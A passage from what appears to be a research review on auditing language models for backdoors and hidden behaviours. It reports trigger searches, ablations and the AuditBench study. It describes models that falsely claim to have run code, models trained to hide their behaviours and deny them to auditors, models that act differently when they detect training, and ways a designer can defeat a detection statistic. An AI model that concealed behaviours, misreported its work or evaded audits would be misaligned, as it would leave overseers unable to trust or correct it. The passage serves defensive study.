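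The models had only about 360 million parameters. The method requires the original model and several harmless fine-tunes of it. Khilar found that a designer who knows the statistic can defeat it without weakening the backdoor. The backdoor still worked 97 percent of the time after all the examined weights were restored to their original values, so the statistic detects a trace of the trigger rather than the mechanism that responds to it.

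In *ToxScreen*, the benchmark behind the forum post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested searches that run the model. They trained roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The defender knows which behaviour to look for but has no training data or clean copy of the model. In one test, they added each candidate string in turn to about 150 prompts and ranked the strings by how often they produced the behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

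This test is easier than a real search because the researchers included the planted trigger among the candidates, along with about 24,000 random tokens. A defender could try every token in the vocabulary but not every phrase. Some models also misbehaved on many strings. In one safety classifier, 97 percent of random candidates produced the wrong label, so ranking first did not show that the trigger had been planted.

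Searches that used gradients to construct a prompt never recovered the trigger, but they found other strings that broke the model's safeguards. In the forum post, Hughes and colleagues report that a scan of candidate tokens recovered 42 percent of triggers when it also measured how much each token disconnects refusal from the weights that produce it. The length of the refusal direction differed too little between clean and backdoored models to be useful. This makes sense geometrically, because a trigger can stop a feature from activating without changing the feature's direction or length on other inputs.

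When a trigger has a meaning, inputs with related meanings are more likely to set off the behaviour too. Hughes and colleagues trained a Llama model to respond to phrases that refer to Joe Biden, and the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the behaviour, up to 97 percent of the time. An auditor could therefore find this backdoor without trying Biden's name.

### Changes without a region

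An input search can also miss a behaviour because no particular input triggers it. Suppose fine-tuning shifts 2,500 perpendicular features by 0.02 each on every input, and each feature normally varies by 0.1. No single feature's shift stands out, but the combined shift has length 1, ten times the normal variation along its direction if the features vary independently. Comparing the two models' average activations would reveal it, as the Activation Difference Lens did in the cake example.

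Finding the shift from answers alone could take far longer. If the shift makes the model favour one side of a question 52 percent of the time instead of 50, the auditor needs about 10,000 answers from each model for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Every relevant question is already inside the affected region, so the difficulty is measuring a small effect.

Hughes and colleagues tested how widely their backdoors were spread through the network by removing half of the attention heads or MLP layers. The success rate of backdoors that stop a model from refusing fell from about 21 percent to 10 or 7 percent, while the models kept about three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. The success rate of backdoors that make answers negative fell from 46 to 26 percent, with a similar loss of general knowledge. They conclude that the refusal backdoors are localised and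 the negativity backdoors are at least as spread out as general ability. The difference is modest, though, because the refusal backdoors lost between half and two thirds of their success and the negativity backdoors lost more than two fifths. Removing components also can't show how many feature directions a backdoor uses.

### Does ordinary training hide behaviours this well?

The theorems about undetectable backdoors assume a designer with unusual control. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that labelled training examples alone can't hide a backdoor this securely. If an attacker trains a model on m labelled examples until it recognises new triggers of the same kind, the training procedure has learned the rule for what counts as a trigger. A defender with m similar labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same procedure. So if a rule is too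 hard for the defender to learn this way, it is also too hard for the attacker to install.

Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one number, the backdoored models classified 86 to 94 percent of new lists correctly, and the defender's models were correct on 85 to 93 percent. When the rule depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, neither group did better than guessing on new lists. The backdoored models still classified 82 to 87 percent of their training lists correctly, so they had memorised many examples without learning a rule that connected them.

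The proof assumes the defender has labelled examples of triggers, perhaps from an earlier incident. It doesn't help an auditor find the first trigger, and Kaneko acknowledges that this barrier remains. For example, a rule that checks for a fixed password is easy to learn, but only from examples that contain the password.

Behaviours that arise by accident should usually be easier to find than behaviours triggered by a password. Nothing in ordinary training rewards a trigger for looking random, and fine-tuning often reuses features that already have a meaning. The trigger in the Terminator experiment was a meaningful year, 1984, even though it never appeared in the training data.

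Christiano and colleagues discuss a model that cooperates when it detects signs of training and misbehaves otherwise. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the kind of concealment in their proof, although a trained network could be hard to understand in a looser sense. Their successful defences may not work on such a model, because those defences rely on a randomly chosen trigger and an accidental trigger depends on the model and its training data. Relearning the function could also reproduce the hidden behaviour, because a similar learning process created it.

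Training can push a model to conceal a behaviour even when nobody has designed a secret trigger. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, then trained the models not to admit to them. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, questioned each one and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary chat access and in 58.0 percent with the best additional tool. The success rate averaged 22.2 percent across tools for the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training against confession.

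One AuditBench behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. The investigator rarely discovered it by asking questions, since the input that triggered it was hard to guess. When a tool made the models write the user's messages, the users they wrote often claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. A stronger investigator would probably do better overall, but Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours which emerge more diffusely may be harder to find than these narrowly fine-tuned ones.

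There is less evidence on behaviours that nobody planted. Kane, Jiao and colleagues studied a Qwen model that sometimes claims to have run code when it can't, in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026). The model showed no sign of this on their test prompts, but a much larger automated search by Chowdhury and colleagues had found prompts that caused it. That search found no prompts that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs.

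Kane and colleagues then tried to separate these behaviours without searching for prompts. They briefly trained the model on open examples of each one, updating only a random fraction p of a LoRA adapter's weights, and calculated

R = (behaviour score when training a fraction p) / (behaviour score when training all the weights)

At p = 5 percent, R was 0.64 for false claims about running code, 0.00 for angry replies and 0.00 for drug recommendations. This suggests that a behaviour the model already has takes less training to bring out. But safety training probably discourages the last two behaviours, which could also make them harder to teach. A test on Gemma avoids that problem: training 5 percent of the adapter was enough to bring out the model's known tendency to express distress, whereas answering in Greek or filling replies with references to birds took at least 25 percent. The auditor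 still has to guess which behaviour to look for, but doesn't have to find the prompt that triggers it.
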